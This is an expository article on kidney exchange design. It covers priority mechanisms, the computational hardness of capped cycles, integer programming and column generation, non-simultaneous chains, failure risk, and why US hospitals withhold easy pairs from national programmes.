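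Recent practice in South Korea suggests that yes-or-no preferences are a simplification for sensitized patients. *Kidney exchange may (re)emerge in Korea* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the results of a centre that carried out six two-way swaps from 2022 to 2025. Five were for patients whose treatment for antibodies against their own donor had failed or seemed likely to fail. Swapping cut the highest antibody reading from 13,228 to 1,350, but some patients still needed treatment before they could take the new kidney. Their doctors were comparing degrees of risk, so a programme that records each kidney as acceptable or not has to choose a cutoff.

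### How much choice the yes-or-no assumption leaves

Where yes-or-no preferences are a fair approximation, efficiency, individual rationality and strategy-proofness are compatible, and the priority mechanism has all three. In October 2026 Tsukamoto gave the first description of the other rules that qualify. The result relies on efficiency, strategy-proofness and two further conditions that matter in practice. Registering an extra donor must never make a patient worse off. If some of the chosen swaps go ahead first, rerunning the rule on the remaining pairs must not change who gets a kidney.

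Programmes need the last condition because they cannot operate on everyone at once. Suppose P and R have their operations today, and Q and T are due next week. If the rule, applied to Q, S, T and U alone, would choose S over Q, then S would have a legitimate complaint. The priority mechanism avoids this problem, since Q still comes before S on the list.

Tsukamoto calls the rules that meet all these conditions "tripolar priority mechanisms" and finds that they all closely resemble the priority mechanism, which settles every conflict with a single list, but use priorities somewhat more flexibly. The result covers only rules that choose patients without a lottery, so it doesn't count against the egalitarian lottery. But a programme that doesn't want a lottery, and accepts the assumption that a kidney is either acceptable or not, has little left to decide except how to prioritise patients.

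## Finding the largest set of exchanges

The priority mechanism is practical because two-way swaps are easy to optimize. In 1965, the mathematician Jack Edmonds published a fast method for finding the largest possible set of swaps, and the New England economists used a version of it. Three-way exchanges allow more transplants, but they make choosing the exchanges a hard computing problem.

### Why a cap on cycle length makes the problem hard

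With no limit on cycle length, the problem is easy again. *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (Abraham, Blum and Sandholm, 2007) describes the standard construction. The patients go in one column and the donors in another. A line worth 1 joins each patient to every donor she can accept, and a line worth 0 joins her to her own donor. A computer can then quickly match patients and donors one to one so that the lines used have the highest total value. A patient matched to her own donor sits out the exchange. Everyone else gets a new kidney, and because each donor is matched to exactly one patient, the transplants always form closed cycles.

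In the invented five-pair pool, the highest total is 4. The programme can reach it with swaps between pairs 1 and 2 and between pairs 3 and 4, or with a four-way cycle in which donor 4 gives to patient 3, donor 3 to patient 1, donor 1 to patient 2 and donor 2 to patient 4. That cycle needs eight operations at once, but the construction cannot rule it out because it values each transplant separately and ignores cycle length.

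Abraham and colleagues proved that finding the largest set of exchanges is NP-hard when a programme caps cycles at three pairs or any larger fixed number. A method guaranteed to solve every case quickly would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, which is to decide whether equal numbers of surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists can be divided into trios with one of each, using only trios from a given list of those willing to work together.

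Abraham and colleagues translate the puzzle into a pool by turning each person into a pair and giving each trio three stand-in pairs, one per member, and some filler pairs. Without these extra pairs, arrows from different trios could join into a cycle that matches no trio on the list. The fillers can complete cycles with either the three members or the three stand-ins, but not both. If the trio forms, the fillers trade with the members, and the stand-ins trade among themselves. If it doesn't, the fillers trade with the stand-ins, and each member must find another trio. Everyone in this pool can get a kidney only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method that worked for every pool would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

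### One yes-or-no decision per cycle

This kind of hardness is about the worst case, and real pools are usually much easier to solve. Programmes commonly write the problem as an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The version Abraham and colleagues favour has one variable for each allowed cycle, equal to 1 if the programme carries out the cycle and 0 if it doesn't. The goal is to maximize the total weight of the chosen cycles, and the only constraint is that no pair can be in more than one of them.

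With a cap of three, the five-pair pool has five possible cycles.

| Cycle | Exchange | Transplants |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 and 2 swap | 2 |
| b | 2 and 4 swap | 2 |
| c | 3 and 4 swap | 2 |
| d | Donor 4 to patient 5, donor 5 to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 4 | 3 |
| e | Donor 4 to patient 1, donor 1 to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 4 | 3 |

If every transplant counts equally, the integer program is:

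```
maximize   2a + 2b + 2c + 3d + 3e

pair 1:    a + e         <= 1
pair 2:    a + b + d + e <= 1
pair 3:    c             <= 1
pair 4:    b + c + d + e <= 1
pair 5:    d             <= 1

a, b, c, d and e are each 0 or 1
```

Cycles b, d and e each use both pair 2 and pair 4, and every other cycle uses at least one of those pairs. Choosing b, d or e therefore rules out all the other cycles and gives at most three transplants. Cycles a and c share no pairs, so both can be chosen, which gives the maximum of four transplants.

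In this formulation, a programme can give extra weight to patients who are hard to match, for fairness, or slightly less weight to three-way cycles, because they are harder to arrange. It can also require the solution to include a transplant for a patient in urgent need.

### Column generation

The number of cycles makes the problem difficult. In Abraham and colleagues' simulated pools, 1,000 pairs had about 3.3 million cycles of two or three pairs, and 5,000 pairs had about 360 million. CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, ran out of memory on half of the pools with 900 pairs and all the pools with 1,000.

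Since the final answer uses only a tiny share of the cycles, Abraham and colleagues used column generation, which starts with a short list of cycles and adds others only when they might improve the result. To find these cycles, the solver first lets the variables be fractions, which makes the problem much easier. It then assigns each pair a number, called a dual value, so that the dual values of the pairs in any listed cycle add up to at least the number of transplants the cycle provides. Because no pair can be in two cycles, the listed cycles cannot provide more transplants than the sum of all the dual values. An unlisted cycle can improve the result only if it provides more transplants than the sum of its pairs' dual values.

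In the five-pair pool, this could go as follows.

1. Start with only cycles b and c. They both need pair 4, so the best result is two transplants. Pair 4 gets a price of 2 and the others get 0.
2. Check the missing cycles. Cycle a provides two transplants and its pairs cost nothing, a surplus of 2. Cycles d and e provide three and cost 2, a surplus of 1. Add cycle a.
3. Solve again. Cycles a and c together give four transplants, and prices of 2 for pair 2 and 2 for pair 4 fit all the listed cycles. Cycles d and e now cost 4 and provide only three transplants, so neither can help.

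The solver has proved that four is the maximum without adding d or e. It could have needed more rounds, because several sets of prices can fit the same list. Prices of 2 each for pairs 1 and 4 would also fit in step 3, but cycle d would still have a surplus, so the solver would have to add d and try again.

A fractional solution may also be impossible to carry out. Suppose three patients can all swap with each other and the programme allows only two-way swaps. Selecting half of each possible swap satisfies every constraint and counts as three transplants, although only two are possible. The solver then has to branch, setting one of the variables to 0 and then to 1 and comparing the results. Abraham and colleagues found that the fractional and whole-number totals rarely differed when exchanges were capped at three pairs.

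They sped up the method by starting with up to 400,000 cycles, many of them found by random walks through the graph, and by discarding unpromising cycles when memory ran short. They also solved the easy version of the problem, which allows cycles of any length, so that the solver could stop as soon as the cycles it had found gave as many transplants. With this shortcut, a pool of 10,000 pairs took about as long to solve as a pool of 6,000 had taken without it.

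Their solver found the best set of exchanges in pools of 10,000 pairs on a computer with one gigabyte of memory. The Alliance for Paired Donation, a US exchange programme, adopted the solver in December 2006 and ran it every two weeks.

### How much three-way exchange adds

A three-way exchange can produce more transplants from a scarce O donor. When a B–O pair swaps with an O–B pair, two patients receive transplants. If the O donor instead gives to the patient of an O–A pair, that pair's donor can give to the patient of an A–B pair, whose donor can give to the first pair's patient, for three transplants. Three-way exchange also helps when an odd number of A–A pairs would leave one without a partner. Both effects occur in a nine-pair example in *Efficient Kidney Exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2007), where two-way swaps give six transplants and adding three-way exchanges gives eight.

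The economists also simulated 500 pools at each of three sizes, using US data on blood types and antibodies. The table shows the average number of patients who could get a kidney.

| Pairs in the pool | Two-way only | Up to three-way | Up to four-way | Any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 21.8 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| 100 | 49.7 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 60.4 |

Three-way exchange provided 77% of the transplants that two-way swaps missed in the smallest pools and 94% in the largest.

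Longer cycles add so little because there are only four blood types. Roth and his co-authors proved that a large pool never needs a cycle of more than four pairs if blood type is the only barrier between patients and other patients' donors. Any cycle of five pairs has two patients with the same blood type, who can take each other's kidneys. If patients 1 and 4 match in this way, the two donors who were going to give to them can switch, and the cycle splits into a three-way exchange among pairs 1, 2 and 3 and a swap between pairs 4 and 5. (A longer argument covers matching patients who are next to each other in the cycle.)

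Real pools don't fit this assumption because they contain many sensitized patients, which makes three-way exchange more valuable. Chang and colleagues drew 25 pools of 200 pairs from the Alliance's historical data. These pools had about a quarter as many arrows as the artificial pools they built for comparison. Two-way swaps could serve 35.1 pairs on average, and adding three-way exchanges raised this to 47.5. That is a gain of 35%, compared with 20% in the 2007 simulations with 100 pairs.

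The conclusion about longer cycles is better supported. Carvalho, Caulfield and colleagues (2023), in *Penalties and Rewards for Fair Learning in Paired Kidney Exchange Programs*, simulated the Canadian programme over time, with new pairs arriving every four months. Three-way cycles made a large difference, but four- and five-way cycles made only a marginal one.

Some surgeons can now handle much larger exchanges. On June 12, 2026, a team at İnönü University in Turkey carried out an eight-way liver exchange, in which each living donor gave part of their liver, according to Boston College's *Groundbreaking achievement* (2026). The 16 simultaneous operations took 22 hours. Sönmez and Ünver, who designed the matching system, identified the cycle. The hospital is the only single centre that can manage ten-way exchanges, which take 20 operating rooms and more than 160 staff. But Sönmez estimates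 that two-way exchanges alone could have achieved 60–70% of the programme's results. In the kidney simulations with 25 pairs, the share was 74%.

### Chains and broken promises

Suppose a donor with type O blood and no patient of their own joins the five-pair pool, and none of the patients has antibodies against this donor. The new donor gives to patient 5, donor 5 to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 4, donor 4 to patient 3, and donor 3 to patient 1. All five patients get a kidney, and donor 1 can still give to someone on the waiting list.

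A chain also removes the need to operate on everyone at once. If a programme spread a cycle over two days, and donor 4 gave to patient 5 on Monday but donor 2 backed out on Tuesday, patient 4 would have lost her donor without receiving a kidney. In a chain, every patient can receive a kidney before her own donor gives one. If donor 2 backs out after patient 2's transplant, patients 4, 3 and 1 miss their planned transplants but still have their donors, and pairs 3 and 4 could swap with each other instead.

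The surgeon Michael Rees used this to start the first non-simultaneous chain in 2007. Earlier chains had ended with a donation to the waiting list, but Rees kept the last donor available as a "bridge donor" who could give to another pair later. The chain produced ten transplants over about a year, according to *NKR Transplant Chains Beyond Kidney Donation* (2021), and the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported it in 2009. Matt Jones started the chain and Ron Bunnell was its first bridge donor, according to Roth (2026), *The first non-simultaneous kidney exchange chain, and the APKD's 20th anniversary*.

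Such a chain could in principle go on forever, but chains often ran out of compatible pairs, and some broke because the bridge donors had waited too long.

### Finding long chains

Chains quickly became the main form of exchange at some programmes. *Finding long chains in kidney exchange using the traveling salesman problem* (Anderson, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2015) reports that chains accounted for about 75% of transplants at both the Alliance and the National Kidney Registry, another large US programme. Some chains had as many as 30 pairs.

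Solvers that used one variable per cycle and one per chain became impractical once chains could have more than four or five transplants, because the number of possible chains grows so fast with their length. The method is also easy to get wrong. *Fast Optimal Clearing of Capped-Chain Barter Exchanges* (2016) identifies an error in the leading column-generation method for chains, published in 2014, and gives a corrected version.

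Anderson and colleagues went back to using one variable per arrow, which represents whether a particular donor gives to a particular patient. Their simpler algorithm first solves the problem without the cap on cycle length. Whenever the solution contains a cycle that is too long, the algorithm adds a constraint that forbids using all of that cycle's arrows together and solves the problem again, until no such cycles are left.

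The other algorithm borrows from the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. A chain resembles a route that may skip some cities. Short cycles get their own variables, and every other exchange has to be part of a chain. Every chain begins with an unattached donor, so a chain that reaches a patient in some group of pairs must have an arrow entering that group from outside. The algorithm enforces this condition, which rules out a long cycle cut off from the unattached donors because it has no such arrow.

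The simpler algorithm was sometimes far faster, but it failed on several pools of moderate size. The travelling-salesman algorithm solved every real pool Anderson and colleagues had encountered, using a single desktop computer. Computers have since become faster, and in 2026 Chang and colleagues took about ten seconds on a laptop to do the harder task of finding a fair lottery over the largest sets of exchanges in a pool of 200 pairs and 10 unattached donors.

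It is less settled how long chains need to be. *Optimizing Kidney Exchange with Transplant Chains* proves that in a standard model chains of more than three transplants stop helping as the pool grows large, but reports that matches in the US national pilot kept improving until the cap on chain length reached 13 or more. One explanation, from *The Need for (long) Chains in Kidney Exchange*, is that long chains help when many patients are highly sensitized and compatible donors are therefore rare. The Canadian simulation found a negligible benefit from chains of more than five, but it drew each patient's compatibility at random for each donor and assumed that nobody left the pool. Both assumptions may make long chains look less useful than they are.

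*Kidney Exchange and the Alliance for Paired Donation* estimates that, in practice, non-simultaneous chains increased the number of exchange transplants by more than 10% and the share of very highly sensitized patients who received a transplant by more than 50%. The estimate comes from the Alliance, which pioneered the method, but it fits the theory that sensitized patients gain the most.

### Guarantees for the worst case

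Theorists still want to know how long the problem can take in the worst case. *A Faster Deterministic Algorithm for Kidney Exchange via Representative Set* (Tian and Xiao, 2026) describes the fastest known exact method that makes no random choices. To decide whether a pool allows t transplants, it takes time proportional to 6.855^t, multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly with the size of the pool. The previous record was 14.34^t. For ten transplants, the new method cuts the main factor from about 370 billion to about 230 million.

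The algorithm builds exchanges one transplant at a time. At each stage, all that matters about a partial solution is which pairs it has used, since these are no longer available. The algorithm can therefore discard most partial solutions and keep a small collection that contains a suitable one for every way of completing the exchanges.

*Kidney Exchange: Faster Parameterized Algorithms and Tighter Lower Bounds* (Banik, Bhore and colleagues, 2025) announced a bound of 10.88^t, but Tian and Xiao found a mistake in the proof. The earlier method gives each pair one of t colours and looks for a solution in which no colour repeats. But a solution may need more than t pairs. For example, if the target is ten transplants and the only exchanges available are two nine-way cycles, the solution has 18 pairs, so ten colours are not enough.

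The mistake does not affect their other results, including that the problem remains NP-hard when the pool has no cycles and there is a fixed cap on the length of chains. Chang and colleagues showed that a programme combining two-way swaps with chains of at most two transplants can find the best solution quickly, but that the problem becomes NP-hard when chains can have three.

These guarantees matter little in the daily work of exchange programmes. For 40 transplants, 6.855^t has 34 digits, while integer programming solves pools with that many transplants in seconds, though it is not guaranteed to do so every time.

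### When a match fails its final tests

The compatibility graph is partly a prediction, because programmes usually base the arrows on medical records and carry out the final crossmatch only after choosing the exchanges. These tests often reveal new incompatibilities. Patients also fall ill, and donors change their minds.

Suppose each planned transplant has a 70% chance of going ahead, independently of the others. A two-way swap goes ahead only if both transplants do, so it produces 2 × 0.7², or 0.98 transplants on average. A three-way cycle produces 3 × 0.7³, or 1.03. The longer cycle's advantage is therefore about 5%, compared with 50% if every transplant were certain to go ahead, and it disappears if the chance is two thirds or lower.

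A failure does less damage to a chain, because the transplants before it can still go ahead. At 70%, a chain of five produces 1.94 transplants on average and a chain of ten produces 2.27. The last five links add only about a third of a transplant, and they keep five pairs out of other exchanges while the chain is being tested.

An integer program with one variable per cycle can account for the chance that planned transplants fail by weighting each cycle by its expected number of transplants. This is harder with one variable per arrow, because the value of a transplant depends on how many others have to succeed first. Anderson and colleagues extended their approach to cover such failures.

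It also helps to choose exchanges that leave other exchanges possible if they fail. If patient 1 turns out to have antibodies against donor 4, cycle e in the five-pair pool fails, but pairs 2 and 4 can still swap. Abraham and colleagues suggested that a programme could either test a somewhat larger set of possible transplants before settling on the final match or prepare a backup plan for each failure. Either way, it would need more crossmatches than the final exchanges require.

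## Why hospitals keep their easy pairs to themselves

The priority mechanism gives patients no reason to hide a donor or refuse a kidney, but a hospital may still have reason to withhold some of its pairs and match them itself. In 2024, 230 US hospitals performed kidney transplants, according to Lentine and colleagues. Exchange within a single hospital is the older practice, since the first US exchange involved two pairs at the same hospital in Rhode Island.

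In *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, Ashlagi and Roth (2014) argued that hospitals had become the participants whose incentives matter most. More standardized blood testing had left patients and surgeons less room to misreport, and exchanges increasingly linked hospitals that had few other dealings with each other. Michael Rees, director of the Alliance for Paired Donation, told Ashlagi and Roth that "competing matches at home centers is becoming a real problem".

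If hospitals care only about how many of their own patients get a kidney, an allocation is individually rational for them when each hospital gets at least as many transplants as it could arrange among its own pairs.

### With two-way swaps, the guarantee is free

Suppose hospital A has pairs a1 and a2, hospital B has pair b1, and only two swaps are possible:

```
a1 ---- a2 ---- b1
```

Pair a2 can take part in only one swap, so the pool allows at most two transplants. If the programme swaps a2 with b1, hospital A gets one transplant, although it could have had two by swapping a1 with a2 itself. If the programme swaps a1 with a2 instead, hospital A gets both transplants and the total is the same. The patient in pair b1 is left without a transplant, but hospital B could not have found her a donor by itself.

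In any pool with only two-way swaps, some maximum matching gives each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. No pair belongs to two hospitals, so the largest sets of swaps that the hospitals could each make internally combine into one matching for the whole pool. That matching may be far from the largest, but the matroid property guarantees that some maximum matching serves all the same patients, perhaps with different partners. A programme can find such a matching by running the priority mechanism with those patients at the top of the list.

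In the six-pair pool P to U, the order of the list determines which hospitals lose transplants. Suppose one hospital has R and S, another has T and U, and P and Q belong to other hospitals. If P and Q are at the top of the list, the programme swaps P with R and Q with T, so the first two hospitals get one transplant each when each could have had two. If R, S, T and U go first, R swaps with S and T with U. Both orders give four transplants, but P and Q get none under the second.

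A guarantee of this kind makes it safe for a hospital to register all its pairs, but doing so isn't always the hospital's best choice. Making it the best choice is a harder problem, which *Mix and Match* (2010) addresses for two-way exchange.

### With three-way exchange, it can cost transplants

Suppose hospital A has an A–O pair, a1, and an O–A pair, a2, which can swap with each other. Hospital B has an O–B pair, b1, and a B–A pair, b2. a1's donor can give to b1's patient, b1's donor to b2's patient, and b2's donor to a1's patient.

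```
a2 <---> a1 ----> b1
          ^        |
          |        v
          +------- b2
```

The three-way cycle gives three transplants, the most this pool allows, since there is one O donor for two O patients. Hospital A gets only one of the three. The only arrangement that gives hospital A the two transplants it could manage alone is the internal swap, which leaves b1 and b2 with nothing and the pool with two transplants. (Donor a1 could also give directly to patient b2, but that swap yields only two transplants, one for each hospital.)

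The matroid property fails here, since some allocation serves both a1 and a2 but no maximum allocation does. A programme that insists on three transplants may not get them, because hospital A can carry out its swap before the programme runs.

Ashlagi and Roth worked out how many transplants can be lost when a programme guarantees each hospital as many as it could arrange itself. Suppose hospital A has three pairs that could form a three-way cycle among themselves. Two of them could each join a different three-way cycle with two pairs from outside, while the third can only be matched within the hospital. The two outside cycles give six transplants, of which hospital A gets two. To give hospital A the three it could arrange itself, the programme must carry out the internal cycle, and the total falls to three.

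That is the worst case when exchanges can have up to three pairs. A three-way exchange can block at most two other three-way exchanges, because if it blocked three, the programme could carry out those three instead and still serve everyone in the original one. With a cap of k pairs, the guarantee can reduce the total to 1/(k − 1) of the maximum but no lower. If exchanges can have up to four pairs, the programme could lose up to two thirds of the transplants.

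### The average case in simulated pools

Such pools are rare. Ashlagi and Roth generated pools from US data on blood types and antibodies, averaging ten pairs per hospital, and allowed exchanges of up to three pairs. They compared the largest possible number of transplants with the largest number that leaves no hospital worse off. They also simulated a programme without that guarantee, in which hospitals withhold every pair they can match internally.

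| Hospitals | Largest possible total | Largest total with the guarantee | Total when hospitals withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 44.8 |
| 12 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.3 |
| 14 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| 16 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 76.9 |

The last column includes the transplants that hospitals arrange themselves. With 16 hospitals, the guarantee reduces the number of transplants by less than one, while withholding reduces it by about twelve, or 13% of the total.

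The comparison slightly favors the guarantee, because it assumes that hospitals would respond by registering all their pairs. But the simulations also showed that, under a rule that simply maximizes transplants, a hospital gained by withholding pairs when all the others registered theirs, and gained more when the others withheld too. One hospital's withholding therefore gives the rest a stronger reason to do the same.

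Withholding easy pairs does much less damage than having no shared pool at all. *Individual Rationality and Participation in Large Scale, Multi-Hospital Kidney Exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, compared a shared pool with hospitals that matched only their own pairs, about 11 per hospital. Sharing raised the number of transplants by about 50% with two hospitals and almost 300% with 22.

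In a large pool, the programme loses few transplants by keeping the guarantee, because it has more underdemanded pairs than it can match. It has to leave out most O–A pairs in any case, for example, so it can serve the ones their own hospitals could have matched, and the total number of transplants stays the same.

The main exception involves AB–O pairs. The best use for such a pair is a three-way exchange with an O–A pair and an A–AB pair. If a hospital could match its AB–O pair with its own O–AB pair, the guarantee may require the programme to arrange two transplants instead of three. AB–O pairs make up about 1% of the pool, and Ashlagi and Roth proved that the loss from the guarantee is about that size in almost every large pool.

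Ashlagi and Roth's theorem requires that no single hospital be too big. In simulations, the condition held for hospitals with at least up to 70 pairs, and no hospital had ever registered more than ten pairs in a month with either the Alliance or the National Kidney Registry. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the theorem does not describe real pools well, because so many patients in them are highly sensitized. They add that withholding is one reason there are so many, since hospitals register the patients they cannot match themselves.

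*Designing a kidney exchange program in Germany* also reports, from simulations of a possible national programme, that transplant centres may do better by holding back some of their pairs, which reduces the total number of transplants. Allowing three-way exchanges and unattached donors made joining more attractive, even though, in theory, three-way exchanges are the reason the guarantee can greatly reduce the number of transplants.

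### What US hospitals actually did

The national pilot's first two match runs had 43 and 62 pairs. The groups that registered them represented 77 transplant programmes, so most of the eligible pairs must have been outside the pilot. Ashlagi and Roth caution that a new exchange with unfamiliar paperwork and no chains would have started small anyway.

*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) provided better evidence, using records of every US kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014. These national records showed which transplants were part of an exchange but not who had arranged it, so the economists obtained separate records from the Registry, the Alliance and the national pilot. They matched about 94% of the three programmes' transplants to the national data by date, hospital and the biological details of donor and patient.

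Hospitals had arranged most exchanges on their own. Of the 4,376 exchange transplants, 62% had a donor and patient at the same hospital and did not go through any of the three programmes. More than 100 hospitals had done exchanges outside these programmes.

These internal exchanges often wasted type O kidneys, which should usually go to type O patients. The Registry gave 6.5% of its O donors' kidneys to patients of other types, and about half of those patients were highly sensitized, so an O kidney may have been their only chance. In exchanges inside hospitals, the share was 22.8%, and almost none of those patients were highly sensitized. If each such transplant left one other patient without a kidney, matching the Registry's rate would have added about 250 transplants over the seven years.

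Patients in hospitals' own exchanges also had antibodies against fewer donors, 18% on average compared with 35% for the Registry's patients. Only 13.8% of the pairs that joined the Registry were overdemanded. Both findings are what one would expect if hospitals matched their easy pairs themselves and sent the rest to the Registry. However, no dataset lists the pairs that hospitals could have registered but didn't, so the economists could not test this directly.

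Countries often match their easy pairs at home too. According to *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024), cross-border programmes in Europe often receive only the pairs that national programmes have failed to match.

The 62% figure is more than a decade old, and newer data do not replace it. The number of exchange transplants has roughly doubled since 2014. The National Kidney Registry (2024) reports that it facilitated 1,439 of the country's 6,288 living-donor transplants in 2023, but the 1,439 include some direct donations within a single hospital. *Temporal trends in kidney paired donation in the United States* (2024) found that 40% of transplant programmes did no exchange transplants in 2021, and called for more detailed national data.

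Internal exchange may have become easier as transplant programmes have grown. The number of hospitals that carry out more than 100 kidney transplants a year rose from 57 in 2013 to 103 in 2024, according to Lentine and colleagues, and Agarwal and colleagues found that larger participating hospitals arranged more of their exchanges outside the Registry. A single centre can do many exchanges on its own. *Innovative strategies in kidney paired donation* describes one in a region without a large national registry that did 135 exchange transplants in a year.

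### How many transplants are lost

Small pools produce fewer transplants per donor, because each donor has fewer possible recipients. To measure the loss, Agarwal and colleagues simulated the Registry day by day. Pairs and unattached donors arrived at the rates in the Registry's records, the matching software proposed exchanges, some proposals failed, and some patients left without a transplant. Ashlagi, who had written matching software for several exchange programmes, knew the weights that the Registry's algorithm used. The economists then reran the simulation with fewer or more arrivals.

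| Programme | Donors arriving per year | Transplants per donor |
|---|---|---|
| Median hospital | 9 | 0.16 |
| Hospital at the 90th percentile | 27 | 0.29 |
| Methodist Hospital, San Antonio (the largest) | 109 | 0.42 |
| National Kidney Registry | About 530 | 0.51 |
| A programme twice the Registry's size | About 1,060 | 0.55 |

At these rates, nine donors produce 1.4 transplants a year in a median hospital, but would produce 4.6 in a pool as efficient as the Registry. Across all hospitals, such differences add up to about 500 lost transplants a year, compared with the roughly 800 exchange transplants that took place. At an estimated value to society of $1.1 million per transplant, the loss is more than $500 million a year.

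That estimate assumes that hospitals' pairs resemble the Registry's and that hospitals do their internal matching in isolation. Other assumptions about the mix of pairs gave estimates between 432 and 645 lost transplants. The economists regard 240 lost transplants as conservative. That total includes about 144 from hospitals outside the Registry, assuming that those in the other two programmes matched as efficiently as the programmes did, and another 103 from the 17 participating hospitals that used the Registry least.

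The table also suggests that a single national programme isn't necessary. Once a programme is as large as the Registry, doubling its size raises the number of transplants per donor by only about 7%, so two or three large programmes could achieve nearly all the gains.

### Rewarding a hospital for what each pair adds

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the loss to two causes. One is how programmes reward hospitals. A hospital's reward for registering a pair is, in effect, its patient's chance of receiving a kidney, which can be very different from the number of transplants the pair makes possible.

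A simplified pool with only blood types A and O shows the difference. If the pool is large and O–A pairs outnumber A–O pairs, the most transplants possible is:

```
2 x (A-O pairs)  +  1 x (A-A and O-O pairs)  +  0 x (O-A pairs)
```

An extra A–O pair adds two transplants because it can swap with an O–A pair that would otherwise go unmatched. An extra A–A pair can swap with others like it, so it adds one. An extra O–A pair adds none, because more O–A pairs are already waiting than can be matched.

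A hospital with two A–O pairs can get two transplants by having them swap with each other. If it registers both, each can swap with an O–A pair, which makes four transplants. But overdemanded pairs like these had only about an 80% chance of a match at the Registry, so the hospital can expect only 1.6 transplants for its own patients. A hospital that wants the best for its patients will therefore match the pairs internally, which means two fewer transplants overall.

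The simulations based on real data gave less extreme values than the formula, but the gap remained.

| What the hospital registers | Chance of a match | Transplants added |
|---|---|---|
| Unattached type O donor | 0.93 | 1.74 |
| Overdemanded pair, patient with few antibodies | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Underdemanded pair, patient with few antibodies | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The economists propose rewarding hospitals with the number of transplants that each registration adds. The hospital with two A–O pairs would then earn 2 × 1.34, or about 2.7 transplants, which is more than the two it could do on its own. Each hospital would register a pair whenever the pair adds more to the pool than the hospital gives up, which would also produce the most transplants overall. Economists usually recommend the same rule for paying suppliers with money.

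The programme can give these rewards if it is large enough. Suppose the simplified pool has ten A–O pairs and 30 O–A pairs. They allow 20 transplants, ten for A–O patients and ten for O–A patients. The programme has to choose which ten of the 30 O–A patients receive a transplant, and it can choose them from the hospitals that registered the A–O pairs. Each A–O pair then brings its hospital two transplants, exactly the number it adds, and the rewards use up all 20. The total rewards equal the available transplants whenever doubling every kind of registration would double the number of transplants, which is approximately true at the Registry's size. A smaller programme would have to give hospitals slightly less than each pair adds.

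A hospital that sends an A–O pair this month may not have an O–A patient until next year, so the programme would need to keep a running balance of points. Under this rule, an O–A patient's chance of getting a kidney also depends partly on what other pairs her hospital has to offer. Agarwal and colleagues defend the idea as fair to hospitals in the long run, but that doesn't necessarily make it fair to her.

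### Costs and logistics

The other cause is the expense and trouble of taking part. The Registry charged hospitals about $10,000 a year plus about $4,000 per transplant, and exchanges between hospitals require extra testing and coordination. A hospital receives $100,000 to $160,000 for a transplant but spends most of that on the operation. Most of the $1.1 million benefit goes to the patient, and some goes to the insurer, which no longer pays for dialysis.

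Suppose a hospital values a transplant at $50,000 and registering a pair costs it $10,000. That cost is a fifth of the transplant's value to the hospital but less than a hundredth of its full value to society. The hospital will therefore turn down many exchanges that would be well worth the cost.

Only about 30% of hospitals with around 50 transplants a year took part in the Registry, compared with about 80% of those with around 250. The incentive to withhold pairs cannot explain this difference, because small hospitals have the fewest chances to match pairs internally and so should be the most eager to join a larger pool. A fixed cost of joining would explain it, since a small hospital has fewer transplants to spread the cost over.

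But cost doesn't explain everything either. Of the five hospitals with more than 300 transplants a year, one never used the Registry, one hardly did, and two used it for more than three quarters of their exchanges. Staff at Cornell, a heavy user, said one of their main reasons was the importance of contributing to a national programme.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by estimating how many extra transplants better rewards alone would produce. They could not tell from their data how strongly hospitals respond to rewards, so they tried a range of assumptions and got estimates of 55 to 120 a year. Even the conservative estimate of the total loss is 240, so costs and other hospital motives probably account for a large share. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (2026) cites their work in attributing withholding to administrative, testing and coordination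 costs, but Agarwal and colleagues' estimates suggest that costs explain only part of it.

More recent evidence supports the importance of billing. Lentine, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Managing the Costs of Kidney Paired Donation*, surveyed US living-donor programmes and found that they cover the costs of exchange in various ways. The survey also found gaps in financial infrastructure, with few programmes formally analysing their volumes to decide how much to invest in exchange. According to *Navigating a Quandary in Kidney Exchange Programs*, differences between hospitals in what they charge for evaluating a donor and removing a kidney have delayed transplants. If a donor travels elsewhere to donate, the hospital that evaluated them may have paid for the tests and received no kidney in return.

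Exchanging kidneys with other hospitals isn't necessarily more expensive in total. *Economic Evaluations of Kidney Paired Donation, ABO-Incompatible Kidney Transplantation, and Maintenance Dialysis* reports that at the Mayo Clinic, the first 30 days cost $124,660 for a local exchange, $109,769 for an external one, and $115,597 for an ordinary living-donor transplant. After a year the costs had converged. Shipping a kidney added between $1,912 and $9,468. These figures come from one clinic, but they suggest that the difficulty lies more in who pays, and when, than in the total cost.

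### Requiring hospitals to take part

The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada require hospitals to use a single national programme. A similar rule in the United States would probably need an act of Congress and would be hard to enforce, because a hospital could report its internal exchanges as direct donations. Ashlagi and Roth point out that a hospital could also register all its pairs but set the distance they are willing to travel to zero, so that only internal matches are acceptable.

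A ban on internal exchange could also backfire if taking part in a national programme remains expensive. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a hospital can find transplants for 30% of its pairs internally, while a national programme could find them for 50%. The hospital values each transplant at $50,000. Without a ban, it registers its pairs only if doing so costs less than $10,000 each, the value of the extra 20%. With a ban, its only alternative is no exchange, so it will pay up to $25,000 per pair. Hospitals with costs between $10,000 and $25,000 would therefore join, and more of their patients would get kidneys. But a hospital with costs above $25,000 would stop exchanging, and the 30% of pairs it used to match would lose those transplants. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest reimbursing hospitals for the costs of taking part, with or without a mandate.

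## Matching rules that reward hospitals for full disclosure

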